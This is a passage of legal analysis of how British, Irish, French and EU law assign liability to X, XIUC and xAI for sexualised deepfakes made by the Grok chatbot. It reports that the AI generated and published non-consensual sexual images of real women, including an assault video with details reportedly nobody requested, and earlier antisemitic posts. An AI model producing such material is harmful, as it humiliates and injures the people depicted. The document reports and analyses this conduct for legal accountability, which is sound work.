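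Ofcom might also be able to reach xAI through common ownership. The Act treats the company that controls who can use a platform as its provider. For X in Britain, that company is XIUC. Under certain conditions, a schedule to the Act also lets Ofcom hold liable other companies in the provider's group, including sister companies, and individuals who control the provider. Ofcom has not announced any plan to use this power. If it did use it, xAI could be held liable for its part in X's failure, but still not for images that never left the app.

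Ofcom has since narrowed the investigation. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) records Ofcom's finding that some accounts could still open age-restricted pornography on X without proving that their holders were adults. XIUC corrected the fault, which was not directly connected to the reports about Grok. In an update of 14 October, Ofcom set aside the duties towards children, without making findings on them, and kept the duties about illegal content. It had not yet issued a provisional notice of contravention, which would set out what Ofcom thinks XIUC did wrong, and it planned another update before the end of the year.

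If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine XIUC £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom warned in February that such investigations take months, and this one has been slower than the Amsterdam case, where the judge ruled seven weeks after Offlimits sent its first letter. But the judge needed only justified doubt about the safeguards, while Ofcom must establish a breach and then hear XIUC's response before it can impose a penalty.

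### Is @grok a "user" of X?

Content shared on X falls under the Act because users share it. @grok is a bot, so its own posts may not qualify. Under section 55 of the Act, a bot may count as a user of a service if its functions include interacting with user-generated content and neither the service's provider nor anyone acting on the provider's behalf controls it.

@grok clearly meets the first condition, since it replies to people's posts. The second is easy to apply when the host and the developer are unrelated. If an independent xAI ran the account for its own purposes, @grok would be a user, its posts would be user-generated content, and XIUC would have to deal with any illegal posts as it would with any other user's. @grok was in that position only briefly, if at all, because the duties about illegal content took effect on 17 March 2025 and xAI bought X eleven days later.

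Common ownership probably does not change the answer, because the rule refers to control by the provider, not by its corporate group. SpaceX controls both XIUC and xAI, but that does not give XIUC control of xAI's bot. The words "on behalf of" are more open to dispute. X presents Grok as an enhancement of its own functions, so XIUC could argue that xAI runs the account for it as a supplier. Whether that is true would depend largely on the contracts between the two companies, which are not public.

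If the argument succeeded, @grok would not be a user, and XIUC could, oddly, have lighter duties over posts by a bot it controlled than over posts by a stranger's bot. The Act provides some protection against this because it treats content that a person generates or shares with an automated tool as that person's content. Ofcom could therefore say that whoever tagged @grok had used it as a tool. This reading is a slight stretch, since the reply comes from @grok's account and the person who tagged it cannot delete it. If other users repost the picture, the repost counts as their content in any case.

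XIUC would also struggle to reconcile the argument with what its affiliates have told other authorities. xAI told the Canadian regulator that @grok is in many ways like any other user account. X Brasil told the Brazilian authorities that it could not intervene, partly because xAI operates the account. In Britain, that statement about who operates @grok would help to bring the account's posts under XIUC's duties.

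Ofcom has not published its reasoning on the point, and neither of its notices cites section 55. It wrote that people were using the Grok account "to create and share" deepfakes, which fits treating the bot as a user's tool slightly better than treating it as a user. Ofcom may have to choose between the two readings if XIUC contests the matter.

Many offences depend on what the offender intended or believed. Under another provision of the Act, a platform judging whether a bot's post is illegal must consider the state of mind of the person who controls the bot, or who may be assumed to control it. For @grok, this would be somebody at xAI who had never seen the picture. The post could still be illegal, at least where the offence is sharing an intimate image without consent. xAI intended the account to publish what the model made, and it could hardly have had grounds to believe that the women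 in thousands of strangers' requests had consented.

### Changing the law on chatbots

British ministers have acknowledged the gap in the Act. In a letter to the opposition on 2 March 2026, Hanson and Levitt (*Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*, 2026) described its application to generative AI as "uneven". They proposed a power to bring unregulated AI services under the Act by regulation, with duties to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content. The Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April, includes that power (MLex, *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties*, 2026).

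Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK lawmakers back liability for tech execs, scale back AI chatbots proposal* that the UK Parliament rejected proposals in April to make the developers of harmful chatbots criminally liable.

The power has not yet changed what Ofcom can do. On 8 December the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) opened a consultation on which services to cover and what to require of them. It runs until 26 January 2027, and the government intends to put regulations before Parliament later that year. According to DCMS's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), providers would have to assess and reduce the risk that their service generates illegal material, and Ofcom could fine them on the same scale as platforms. xAI would then have duties over the private picture in Leeds, for which no company currently has any. The new duties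 would presumably not apply to images from January 2026.

Other parts of the Crime and Policing Act assign duties to host and developer sooner. Platforms must remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a report and prevent people from uploading it again. Individuals can face criminal liability if a platform fails to meet this duty, according to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026). Developers face a new offence of making or supplying a generator of intimate images. According to Slaughter and May's *Who answers for AI*, the offence also applies outside the UK, carries up to three years in prison, and was due to come into force on 29 June 2026.

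It is doubtful whether that offence covers Grok. An app that exists only to undress people is an obvious target. xAI would answer that it supplies a general image model which some people misuse, and prosecutors would have to show that xAI still supplied it "for use as" such a generator. They could point to the January images, but Grok had more restrictions by June.

### Two companies can control the same data

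The ICO could name both companies because data-protection duties fall on the controller of the data, whether or not it runs a platform. A photograph of an identifiable woman is personal data both on X and in the Grok app. The ICO announced that it would examine how both companies developed and deployed Grok, including their legal grounds for using personal data and the safeguards they built in (ICO, 2026). It said it had not yet reached a view on whether there was enough evidence of a breach. The maximum fine is £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

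If two companies decide together why and how to use the data, they are joint controllers. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this rule broadly in *Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018), a case about a German training academy with a page on Facebook. Facebook placed cookies on visitors' devices and gave the academy anonymous statistics about them. A regulator ordered the academy to take the page down because nobody had told visitors about the cookies. The academy replied that it had no access to the data, which Facebook collected.

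The Court held the academy jointly responsible because it had given Facebook the opportunity to place the cookies by opening the page, and had helped to decide whose data Facebook would process and for what purpose by choosing criteria for its statistics. The academy did not need access to the data to be jointly responsible. The Court added that merely using a social network does not make someone a controller, and that joint responsibility does not have to be equal, since the parties may be involved at different stages and to different degrees.

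Like the academy, xAI runs its @grok account on another company's platform, but it also does most of the processing, because its model turns the photograph into a new picture. X's role is harder to judge. X let xAI put an edit button on its users' pictures, let @grok answer in their threads, and benefited from the attention, which looks like a shared decision about how to use the photographs. In *Fashion ID* (2019), the Court held that a joint controller is responsible only for the operations it helps to determine, so X would have less responsibility for an image that somebody uploads to grok.com and never posts.

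*Russmedia*, the December 2025 ruling on an online marketplace, matters more for hosts. An unknown person had posted an advertisement saying that a Romanian woman offered sexual services, using her photographs and telephone number without her consent. The marketplace removed the advertisement within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it. The Court treated the marketplace as a controller together with the advertiser because the marketplace published advertisements for its own commercial purposes and its terms gave it wide rights to reuse and distribute them.

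Before publishing advertisements, the marketplace therefore had to identify any that contained sensitive data, such as data about a person's sex life, and check that the advertiser was the person described or had that person's explicit consent. It could not use the hosting exemption to avoid these duties.

On this reasoning, XIUC could be a controller for the sexualised images on X, and prompt removal after a complaint would not be enough. X also takes broad rights over what its users post and earns money from showing it. But a marketplace can check classified advertisements more easily than a social platform can check every reply, and the Court did not have to decide about social platforms. The ruling came after Brexit, so British courts may take account of it but need not follow it, while the Irish regulator must.

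Joint control helps a victim because each controller involved in an unlawful use of data can owe her full compensation. The companies then have to settle their shares between themselves. If both companies were controllers for the picture, the woman in Leeds would not need to find out which one's decision led to it.

### Ireland: XIUC twice

The Irish Data Protection Commission is XIUC's lead data protection regulator for the whole EU because the company has its main establishment in Dublin. It opened its first inquiry over Grok on 11 April 2025, two weeks after xAI bought X. The inquiry examined whether XIUC had lawfully used the public posts of European users to train Grok's language models (Data Protection Commission, 2025).

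The commission acknowledged in the same announcement that xAI develops those models, but it named XIUC because XIUC controlled the posts under examination. The host is therefore under investigation for supplying posts to the developer, rather than for anything that Grok wrote. The practice began before the merger. In August 2024 the commission went to the Irish High Court over it, and the company, then called Twitter International, agreed to suspend its use of European posts it had processed for this purpose between May and August of that year.

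In February 2026 the commission opened a second inquiry into XIUC, this time over sexualised images made with Grok on X. The Irish and British regulators were thus applying the same type of law to the same images, but only the ICO named xAI as well. A likely reason is that a company without an establishment in the EU has no lead regulator there, so each country's authority can act against it only for its own territory. An Irish inquiry into xAI might have covered only people in Ireland, while an inquiry into XIUC covers the whole EU. Britain left the lead-regulator system with Brexit, so the ICO acts for the UK alone whichever company it investigates.

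Neither Irish inquiry appears to have produced a decision. The Amsterdam judge treated both companies as controllers but discussed the point only briefly, which gives the commission little to rely on.

### Jess Asato against xAI

Jess Asato filed suit in London on 3 June 2026 against xAI alone. She had publicly condemned Grok's image edits on 6 January. JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk's xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026) reports, from her court filing, that users began asking Grok for similar images of her around 11 January. xAI told the Canadian regulator that it had already blocked sexualised images of identifiable people on @grok by 8 January.

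One result was a video, made from a television interview, that showed men assaulting Asato. She says no user had asked for parts of it, such as the men pulling up her clothing. Stanciuc (2026), in *A UK MP's lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers*, says the case depends on whether the user or the company that built the system made the image.

Asato's lawyers name xAI as the controller for Grok's design, training and instructions and for the images it published. Their main evidence is the system prompt, which they say set "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content" and instructed Grok to "assume good intent". They rely on data-protection law and on misuse of private information, a civil claim in English law that protects people where they can reasonably expect privacy. Asato asks for damages, a declaration that xAI acted unlawfully, deletion of every copy, and permanent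 measures to stop Grok from making images of her or training on her data.

The developer answered on 29 October. According to Claims Journal, it argued that reasonable viewers would see the pictures it had left online as obviously artificial and implausible, so she could have no expectation of privacy in them. The company had removed others, including the assault video, for breaching its terms. It also argued that it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts".

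The argument about fiction is stronger under privacy law than under data-protection law. English courts have held, for example in *McKennitt v Ash* (2006), that private information can deserve protection whether or not it is true, but that was about claims a reader might believe. A picture that everyone can see is invented arguably tells them nothing about the woman it shows. But a realistic image of a real woman's body can humiliate her even when viewers know its origin, and the privacy tort also protects dignity. Under data-protection law, a picture of an identifiable person generally counts as data about her, even if it is invented. In *Russmedia*, the Court treated the claim that the woman sold sex as sensitive data even though it was false.

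The argument about prompts would be more persuasive if Grok had only produced what users asked for. A controller does not have to decide everything, as the training academy's case showed. If Asato can prove that Grok's instructions or its rewriting of requests added the details she describes, xAI decided a good part of what the video showed. The court has not yet ruled on any of these allegations.

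In her reply to the defence, Asato says xAI admits publishing the results "from an account it controls". This is her summary, not xAI's wording. If it is accurate, xAI has conceded that it runs @grok, which the Hamburg court assumed without explanation. That would also explain why xAI could remove pictures from X. xAI would lose its simplest defence, that X published the images, though it could still argue that X was a controller too. Asato did not have to sue X to obtain the order she most wants, since only xAI can change what Grok generates.

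### France: companies and individuals under suspicion

The French investigation is criminal and began with X's algorithms, before the image edits. Prosecutors suspected that people at X had manipulated the recommendation system and fraudulently extracted data. They later extended the investigation to Grok's posts denying the Holocaust, which is a crime in France, and then to the sexualised images. Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026) reports that police searched X's Paris office on 3 February 2026 with Europol, the EU's police agency.

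Musk did not appear for questioning on 20 April. On 7 May the prosecutor's office announced a judicial investigation, which puts independent investigating judges in charge. The office asked the judges to place five parties under formal investigation: X Corp., X.AI Holdings Corp., xAI, Musk, and Linda Yaccarino, the former chief executive of X. According to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026), the suspicions include complicity in distributing child pornography and the creation of sexual deepfakes by Grok.

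The French prosecutors' list is the longest, but it leaves out XIUC, the only company that Ofcom, the ICO and the Irish commission all named. Those regulators looked for the provider or controller of a service. French prosecutors look for people who took part in an offence or knowingly helped with it, and for companies whose leaders or representatives committed one on their behalf. They can therefore reach Musk, whom no regulator listed, and the holding company that owned both businesses before SpaceX bought it.

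The prosecutor's request names all five together without matching each to a particular suspicion, so it does not show that prosecutors think all five are responsible for the images. Some of the suspicions would fit some of them badly. Yaccarino announced her departure from X in July 2025, five months before the wave of image edits, so any case against her presumably concerns earlier events. xAI had little to do with X's recommendation system before the merger, and X Corp. did not train Grok.

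The judges may place someone under formal investigation if they find serious or consistent evidence that the person may have taken part in an offence. This is not a conviction, and the judges can later drop the case without a trial. If a suspect refuses to appear, the judges can issue a warrant that has the same effect as formal investigation. Nobody seriously disputes that @grok published sexualised images, but criminal guilt would require proof of what particular people knew and did. In July 2025 Musk denied the original accusations and called the investigation "politically motivated".

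The judges do not seem to have granted the request by the end of August. *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (Noude, 2026) reports that Johanna Brousse, who heads the cybercrime section at the Paris prosecutor's office, was about to publish a book calling for Musk to be placed under formal investigation. The book is not evidence of guilt, and Musk's lawyers may well cite it as a sign of bias. There has been no clear public sign since then that the judges have acted against any of the five.

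## The Digital Services Act: Grok as part of X's service

The European Commission has less choice over whom to investigate about Grok than French prosecutors, who can pursue anyone they suspect of taking part in a crime. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission supervises the companies that provide very large online platforms, meaning platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so its Grok investigation targets X. In December 2025, however, it interpreted "provider" broadly enough to fine a holding company and Elon Musk personally.

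Two sets of rules in the Act apply to @grok. One limits a host's liability for individual illegal posts, and the other requires the largest platforms to look for and reduce dangers in their own services. A host can satisfy one set and still break the other. For example, X could remove every deepfake within minutes of a report and still be at fault for launching the tool without considering how people would use it.

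### The hosting exemption

Article 6 contains the hosting exemption, which Google tried and failed to use in Munich. It protects a company that stores information at the request of a "recipient of the service", meaning any person or company that uses the service. The host is not liable if it doesn't know the information is illegal, or if it removes it promptly once it knows. If someone claims damages, the host also loses its protection if it knew of facts that made the illegality obvious.

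A user's report gives the host knowledge of illegal content if a careful host could recognise the illegality from it without a detailed legal examination. Anyone at X can recognise a picture that has been altered to undress a child. But a man whom @grok falsely called a rioter would have to send evidence with his report, such as proof that he was at home that evening, because X's staff could not tell from the post that it was false.

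Whether a post is illegal and what the victim can claim depend on other laws, mostly national ones, not on the exemption. It also does not prevent injunctions like those in Amsterdam.

Whether the hosting exemption covers @grok's posts depends mainly on whose information they contain. The exemption covers only information that a recipient of the service has provided, so a host has no protection for its own statements. Under Article 6(2), it also does not apply when the recipient acts under the host's authority or control. Without that exception, a platform could avoid liability for its own statements by having an employee post them from a personal account.

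### Three arrangements

Suppose a company in Lyon with no connection to X runs a fact-checking bot on the platform, and the bot accuses the innocent man. The company is the recipient, even though software composed the post. XIUC is exempt until it learns that the post is illegal, and then has to remove it. If the bot repeats the accusation an hour later in different words, XIUC may well not have to act until it receives a second report.

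Article 23 of the Act requires online platforms to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content, for a reasonable period after warning them. If the Lyon bot kept producing such posts, XIUC would have to suspend it.

If XIUC ran the bot itself, it would have no exemption. It would be in roughly the position the Munich court assigned to Google, and the man could sue XIUC over the post without reporting it first.

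@grok falls between these two cases. xAI operates the account, according to the Hamburg court and the Canadian privacy commissioner, and xAI and XIUC have the same owner. On a literal reading of Article 6(2), XIUC keeps its exemption because sharing an owner with xAI does not give XIUC control of xAI. Sharing an owner does not amount to control under the British rule on bots either.

There are arguments against that reading. If X's unpublished contract with xAI lets X decide how the account behaves, xAI arguably acts under X's authority. The EU Court of Justice also held in *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011) that a marketplace can lose the exemption by taking an active role, for instance by promoting particular sellers' offers. But X promotes Grok in general rather than individual replies, which is probably not enough to lose the exemption.

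A better argument comes from the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), which imposed the fine on X. The Commission defined the provider of X as an economic unit that may contain several companies and the shareholder who controls them. It included X.AI Holdings Corp. in that unit because the company then wholly owned both X and the developer of Grok. If "provider" has the same meaning in Article 6, @grok acts under the provider's control and the exemption does not cover its posts. But the Commission based its definition on the purposes of the duties that the Act imposes on platforms, so a national court hearing the man's claim might not apply it to liability.

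If @grok is an ordinary recipient of X's service, X is exempt for its posts, but Article 23 applies to the account. In January 2026 @grok may well have posted manifestly illegal images often enough that Article 23 required X to warn xAI and suspend the account. If @grok is X's own account, X has no recipient to suspend, but it also has no exemption. X's Brazilian subsidiary has said that @grok is subject to the same rules as every other account, which fits the first view.

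The choice greatly affects damages for the hours before somebody reports a post, when most people may see a picture. After a report it matters little, because X then has to remove illegal content either way. Under data-protection law, the exemption matters less since *Russmedia*.

### Assessing risks before they materialise

The duties of very large online platforms do not depend on who wrote a given post. *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) describes the first annual report on systemic risks from the European Board for Digital Services, a body of national regulators. The board stressed that these risks concern a platform's design, functioning and large-scale effects, not individual pieces of content.

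Article 34 requires the provider to assess the systemic risks in the EU that stem from its service and "related systems", including algorithmic systems, or from the way people use the service. The risks fall into four groups:

- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom of expression
- harm to elections, public debate and public security
- gender-based violence, and harm to minors, public health or people's well-being

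Sexualised deepfakes belong in at least three of these. The provider must assess how severe and how probable each risk is every year, and also before it deploys a function likely to have a critical impact on the risks.

Article 35 then requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against these risks. A platform might redesign a feature, test an algorithm, improve its moderation or mark deepfakes clearly. Under Article 42, the provider sends its results to the Commission and later publishes them alongside an independent auditor's report, with confidential passages removed if necessary.

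These rules would also apply to the unrelated bot from Lyon, but less intensively. The Act requires platforms to consider automated misuse of their services, so XIUC would have to consider bots as a group, but it could hardly study the model behind each one. It could more reasonably be expected to study the model behind a bot that it promotes, gives a button to and lets into everyone's threads.

The duty to assess a function before launch fits the events of January 2026 more closely than the other duties do. @grok gained its image tools in stages from March 2025, and the "Edit Image" button followed in December. In March, X could have argued that it did not foresee a critical impact. That argument was much weaker by December, because @grok had already posted praise of Hitler for much of a day, and X knew that the account could alter a stranger's photograph and publish the result.

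The Commission has enforced this duty before. In April 2024 it opened proceedings against TikTok for launching TikTok Lite in France and Spain without first assessing the risks. The app rewarded people for watching videos, and the Commission feared that it would be addictive, especially for children. TikTok suspended the rewards within days, and in August it legally bound itself to withdraw them from the EU permanently. The Commission closed the case in 105 days without having to prove that anyone had become addicted.

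### The Commission's Grok proceedings

The European Commission opened its formal investigation on 26 January 2026. Its announcement, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), names the target only as "X", without specifying which company that means. The Commission suspects that X failed to assess and reduce the risks of deploying Grok's functions on its platform, including illegal sexual images and gender-based violence. It also suspects that X did not send it a special risk report before deploying functions with a critical impact.

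Some summaries describe that report slightly differently. SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* describes it as requested by the Commission, and Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*, writes that X will have to produce it. A new request would be a step towards fixing the problem, but the Commission's wording concerns whether X met a duty that existed before the launch. A report written afterwards would not cure a breach of that duty.

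SCL lists the provisions at stake as Articles 34(1) and (2), 35(1) and 42(2). Article 42(2) deals with content moderation staff, whereas the Commission's December decision placed the duty to submit a risk report in Article 42(4). The announcement of the Grok case may therefore cite the wrong paragraph.

Bellissens also writes that X developed Grok. This is wrong, but the mistake is harmless under these articles because a platform has to assess any feature it deploys, whether it built the feature, bought it or received it from a sister company. This is a considerable advantage over the British investigation, in which Ofcom may first have to establish whether @grok is a user of X. Because the duty falls on the platform, xAI, which could have prevented the images most directly, is not the company under investigation.

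At the same time, the Commission extended its December 2023 investigation to cover X's switch to a recommender system based on Grok, which X had only recently announced, according to Advanced Television's *EC probes Grok, X*. A recommender system selects which posts each person sees, so here Grok ranks what other people have written. X cannot plausibly treat this version of Grok as somebody else's account, because the recommender is central to X's own service and xAI is at most its supplier.

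The Commission does not appear to have announced any findings on Grok by early December 2026. It could accept commitments from X, as it did from TikTok, or impose interim measures if X does not make sufficient changes. Otherwise, the Commission would next issue preliminary findings, and X could respond before it made a decision.

Ten months without findings is not unusual. On 3 December the Commission issued preliminary findings about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, in proceedings it had opened in April 2024. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta had not sufficiently assessed particular tactics that scammers use repeatedly, such as AI-generated endorsements by public figures. The Commission had to study Meta's analysis in detail to make that criticism. If X's reports left Grok out altogether,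 that omission should be easier to prove. But X's first case took two years from opening to fine, and at that pace the Commission would reach a decision on Grok in early 2028.

### Is Grok a "related system"?

In a forthcoming study that she summarised on 3 December 2026, Vergnolle examines whether X was entitled to leave Grok out of its annual risk reports. She finds that none of the three reports mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk. In one of them, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item" and concluded that it had the matter under control.

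X's silence about Grok matters less in the first report, which X submitted in September 2023, about two months before xAI released Grok. Its silence in the other two is much harder to excuse, especially in the third, which was presumably due in the late summer of 2025, after the antisemitic posts.

Vergnolle divides Grok into three variants by the legal and technical links between the businesses. She argues that each is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed all of them. Her summary does not list the variants, but they are presumably the @grok account, the chat inside X, and the standalone app and website. She adds that the self-assessments would be of little use if platforms could choose which integrated services to report on.

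Her article also cites internal documents according to which Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. An assessment might have revealed this. XIUC did not employ that team, but a proper assessment would have involved asking xAI who was responsible for preventing serious harm.

A defender of X's reports could argue that the additional duties attach to the social platform the Commission designated in April 2023, not to everything that X's owners sell. The Act does not define "related systems", but its examples are parts that make a platform work, such as recommender, moderation and advertising systems. Grok is a general model that xAI trains, sells to other businesses and offers on its own website. On this view, Grok resembles a photo-editing app whose users upload their pictures to X, and people don't expect X to assess every such app.

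The threshold of 45 million users supports the same reading. If any connected service counts as a related system, a small chatbot could face the Act's heaviest duties because a large platform links to it. The Commission has also distinguished between functions within one product. It designated Snapchat for its social network but not for its messaging (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). Since a breach can cost a company 6% of its turnover, the company should be able to tell in advance what it has to assess.

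This is a good argument for excluding the standalone app, at least for pictures that never leave it, but a weak one for excluding the chat inside X, which X offers under its own terms, or @grok, which publishes only on X. The comparison with a photo-editing app fails because @grok edits the picture and publishes it in a single step. Even pictures from the standalone app become relevant once people spread them on X, because Article 34 covers risks from the use of a service as well as from its design.

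On 1 May 2025, X told the Commission that X Corp. would continue to operate independently of xAI and that XIUC would have exclusive authority over how X is provided in the EU. X could also argue from that independence that it had no control over xAI's model, but XIUC's authority would still have allowed it to keep @grok off the platform in Europe, whatever xAI wanted. If XIUC could not examine the model itself, it could have asked for evidence of the safeguards before letting the model publish.

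The Commission can win without Vergnolle's broadest claim. Its announcement concerns Grok's functions "in the X service", which covers the account and the chat but not necessarily grok.com. The December button is the harder case because xAI's website edited the picture, but X supplied both the picture and the audience.

### Who pays

On 5 December 2025 the Commission imposed three fines on X totalling €120 million, the first under the Act against any company and the only ones so far against X: €45 million for blue check marks that misled users about which accounts it had verified, €35 million for a deficient archive of advertisements, and €40 million for restricting researchers' access to public data. None of the fines concerned Grok, but the last breach is indirectly relevant to @grok because outsiders need such data to measure what the account publishes.

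The Commission initially kept the decision confidential. Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, recounts that a committee of the US House of Representatives released it in January 2026. The Commission published it some months later, as MLex's *X’s EU digital services law fine decision published* reports. It lists who is liable for the money:

| Person or company | Position in December 2025 | Liable for the fines? |
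|---|---|---|
| XIUC | Provided X in the EU | Yes |
| X Corp. | Owned XIUC through other companies | No |
| X Holdings Corp. | Owned X Corp. | Yes |
| X.AI Holdings Corp. | Owned X Holdings and the developer | Yes |
| xAI ("X.AI Corp." in the decision) | Developed Grok | No |
| Elon Musk | Controlled X.AI Holdings | Yes |
| SpaceX | Controlled by Musk, but did not yet own X | No |

The four liable parties owe the fines jointly and severally, so the Commission can demand the whole amount from any of them and leave them to divide it among themselves. If the Commission imposed a similar fine over Grok, none of them could refuse to pay because of a dispute about which company runs @grok.

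X had argued that only XIUC was the provider. The Commission had addressed the 2023 designation to that company alone, and X said that only the company that actually provides a service can fulfil the duties attached to it. The Commission replied that a subsidiary may just carry out its parent's instructions, in which case the parent has to make the decisions that bring the service into compliance. It borrowed a presumption from EU competition law that a company decisively influences a subsidiary it wholly owns. In Musk's case, its evidence included posts in which he had personally announced changes to the check marks.

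The Commission had at first treated everything Musk controlled as one group, including SpaceX, the tunnelling firm The Boring Company and Neuralink, which makes brain implants. X objected that a company should not be liable for an infringement by an unconnected business. The final list is shorter. It goes up X's chain of ownership and does not include Grok's developer.

### How turnover is counted

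A fine for each breach can reach 6% of the provider's total worldwide annual turnover. To calculate the turnover, the Act borrows a rule from EU merger law, under which one adds together the turnover of

1. the company concerned,
2. the companies it controls,
3. the companies that control it, and
4. the other companies that those parents control.

The maximum fine is based on the turnover of the whole group, so xAI's revenue can raise the maximum for a breach by X, even if xAI has no duty under these articles and is not liable for the fine. If a platform has a turnover of €2 billion and the rest of its group has €18 billion, the maximum per breach rises from €120 million to €1.2 billion.

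In 2025 the Commission did not need the turnover of the wider group, which X had not supplied. X gave only the turnover of X Holdings, and the Commission noted that the three fines together were below 6% of it. The X Holdings figure is blacked out, but it must have been at least €2 billion for this to be true. Bloomberg's *Musk’s X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025) reported that the Commission had not based the fine on the revenues of Musk's wider businesses. This is compatible with the decision, in which the Commission claimed the right to count the whole unit under Musk's control when calculating the ceiling but set fines far below that ceiling.

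SpaceX bought X and xAI in February 2026. By the same reasoning, a decision on Grok could hold SpaceX liable too. Its revenue from rockets and satellites would then count towards the maximum fine, giving its public shareholders a direct interest in what @grok posts.

### X's challenge in court

On 16 February 2026, the parties brought three actions against the decision. heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations* lists one by XIUC and X Holdings, one by X.AI Holdings and one by Musk. The General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, does not appear to have ruled on any of them.

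The action by X.AI Holdings matters most for Grok because the company's only connection with X was ownership. The court notice, EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026), summarises eight objections. X.AI Holdings argues that the Commission never designated it or notified it of the allegations, that a shareholder is not a "provider", and that the doctrine of a single economic unit does not apply under the Act. It also objects to paying for a period before it existed.

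The objection about timing looks strong. The Commission found that the breaches began on 28 August 2023 and had lasted at least 27 months. X.AI Holdings acquired X only in March 2025, so about 19 of those months passed before it owned the platform. In competition cases, a parent company normally answers for the period when it controlled the subsidiary. The complaint about notification also has some merit, because the Commission issued its preliminary findings in July 2024, eight months before the acquisition. Neither objection would protect the group over the image edits, which happened after one holding company owned both businesses.

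If the court accepts the argument about the word "provider", a fine over Grok might fall on XIUC alone. The maximum could still be high, because the turnover rule refers to the group regardless of who is liable. So XIUC could owe more money than it has, and the Commission would have to hope that XIUC's owners paid.

In September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X in court. It complained that the Commission was trying to reach "American companies not present or operating within its jurisdiction" (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). That description fits X Holdings and X.AI Holdings better than XIUC, an Irish company serving users in the EU. The Commission answered that it had a solid case.

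X has meanwhile been complying in part. On 16 July the Commission accepted X's plan to improve transparency and researchers' access to data (European Commission, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026), but the plan does not settle the Grok investigation.

### What ChatGPT's designation means for standalone Grok

All of this applies to Grok only through X. The Digital Services Act might also come to cover Grok directly, since the Commission designated OpenAI's ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that no chatbot had received such a designation before.

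Standalone Grok also searches the internet, so the Commission could in principle designate it on the same basis. The company that provides it, presumably xAI or its renamed successor, would then have its own duty to assess Grok's risks, submit to audits and give researchers access to data, regardless of X's relationship with Grok.

Grok probably has too few users in the EU to reach the designation threshold of 45 million a month. ChatGPT, by comparison, reported 159 million monthly users in the EU. Vergnolle cites an estimate that Grok had 83.5 million monthly users worldwide at the end of 2025. More than half of them would have to be in the EU for Grok to reach the threshold, which is very unlikely. The number may have grown since then, but there is no sign that the Commission is considering a designation.

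Even if Grok were designated as a search engine, the additional duties might not cover the images it generates. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that ChatGPT's designation rests on its search function, while many of its conversations involve no search. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, says the duties should apply when someone asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, but may not apply to a conversation about whom to vote for. For Grok, a request to check whether a photograph shows a riot in Paris would probably count as a search, but a request to undress the woman in it would not.

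Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest that the chat function might qualify as a "related system" of the search engine. Vergnolle relies on the same phrase for Grok. If the Commission interprets it broadly against X, OpenAI may have to assess much more of ChatGPT than its search function. If the Commission interprets it narrowly, neither X's designation nor a future one for Grok would clearly cover image editing on grok.com.

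Stan argues that the other available label, "platform", would have given OpenAI a liability shield by implying that users supply ChatGPT's answers. The concern is reasonable, but under Article 6 a court would still have to decide who provided the particular answer, whatever the Commission called the service. X, for example, is a very large online platform but has no exemption for what it writes itself.

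The Act therefore leaves much the same gap for private images made outside X as its British counterpart does. The EU's new ban on undressing tools is in a different law, the AI Act, and applies regardless of how many people use the tool.

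## The AI Act: provider, deployer and labelling duties

The Digital Services Act applies to Grok through the platform that carries it, while the EU's AI Act places duties first on the company that makes the AI and then on whoever uses it. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the labelling duties relevant to @grok have applied since 2 August 2026.

The EU amended the Act days before that date through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the full text. The regulation bans AI tools for undressing people and gives the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces much of the Act, more power over AI inside very large platforms.

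### Provider, deployer or neither

The Act distinguishes models from systems. A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of tasks, and companies can build it into many products. An AI system is what people use, such as a model with an interface, instructions and filters around it. The language model behind Grok is a general-purpose model, while the Grok app and the @grok bot are systems.

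The provider of a model or system is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. A deployer is anyone who uses a system under their own authority, unless the use is purely personal and non-professional.

xAI is clearly the provider of the model, the app and the website. It is almost certainly the provider of the bot too, since the bot bears the name of xAI's product and posts from an account that xAI runs. It makes no difference that xAI is American or that many people use Grok for free.

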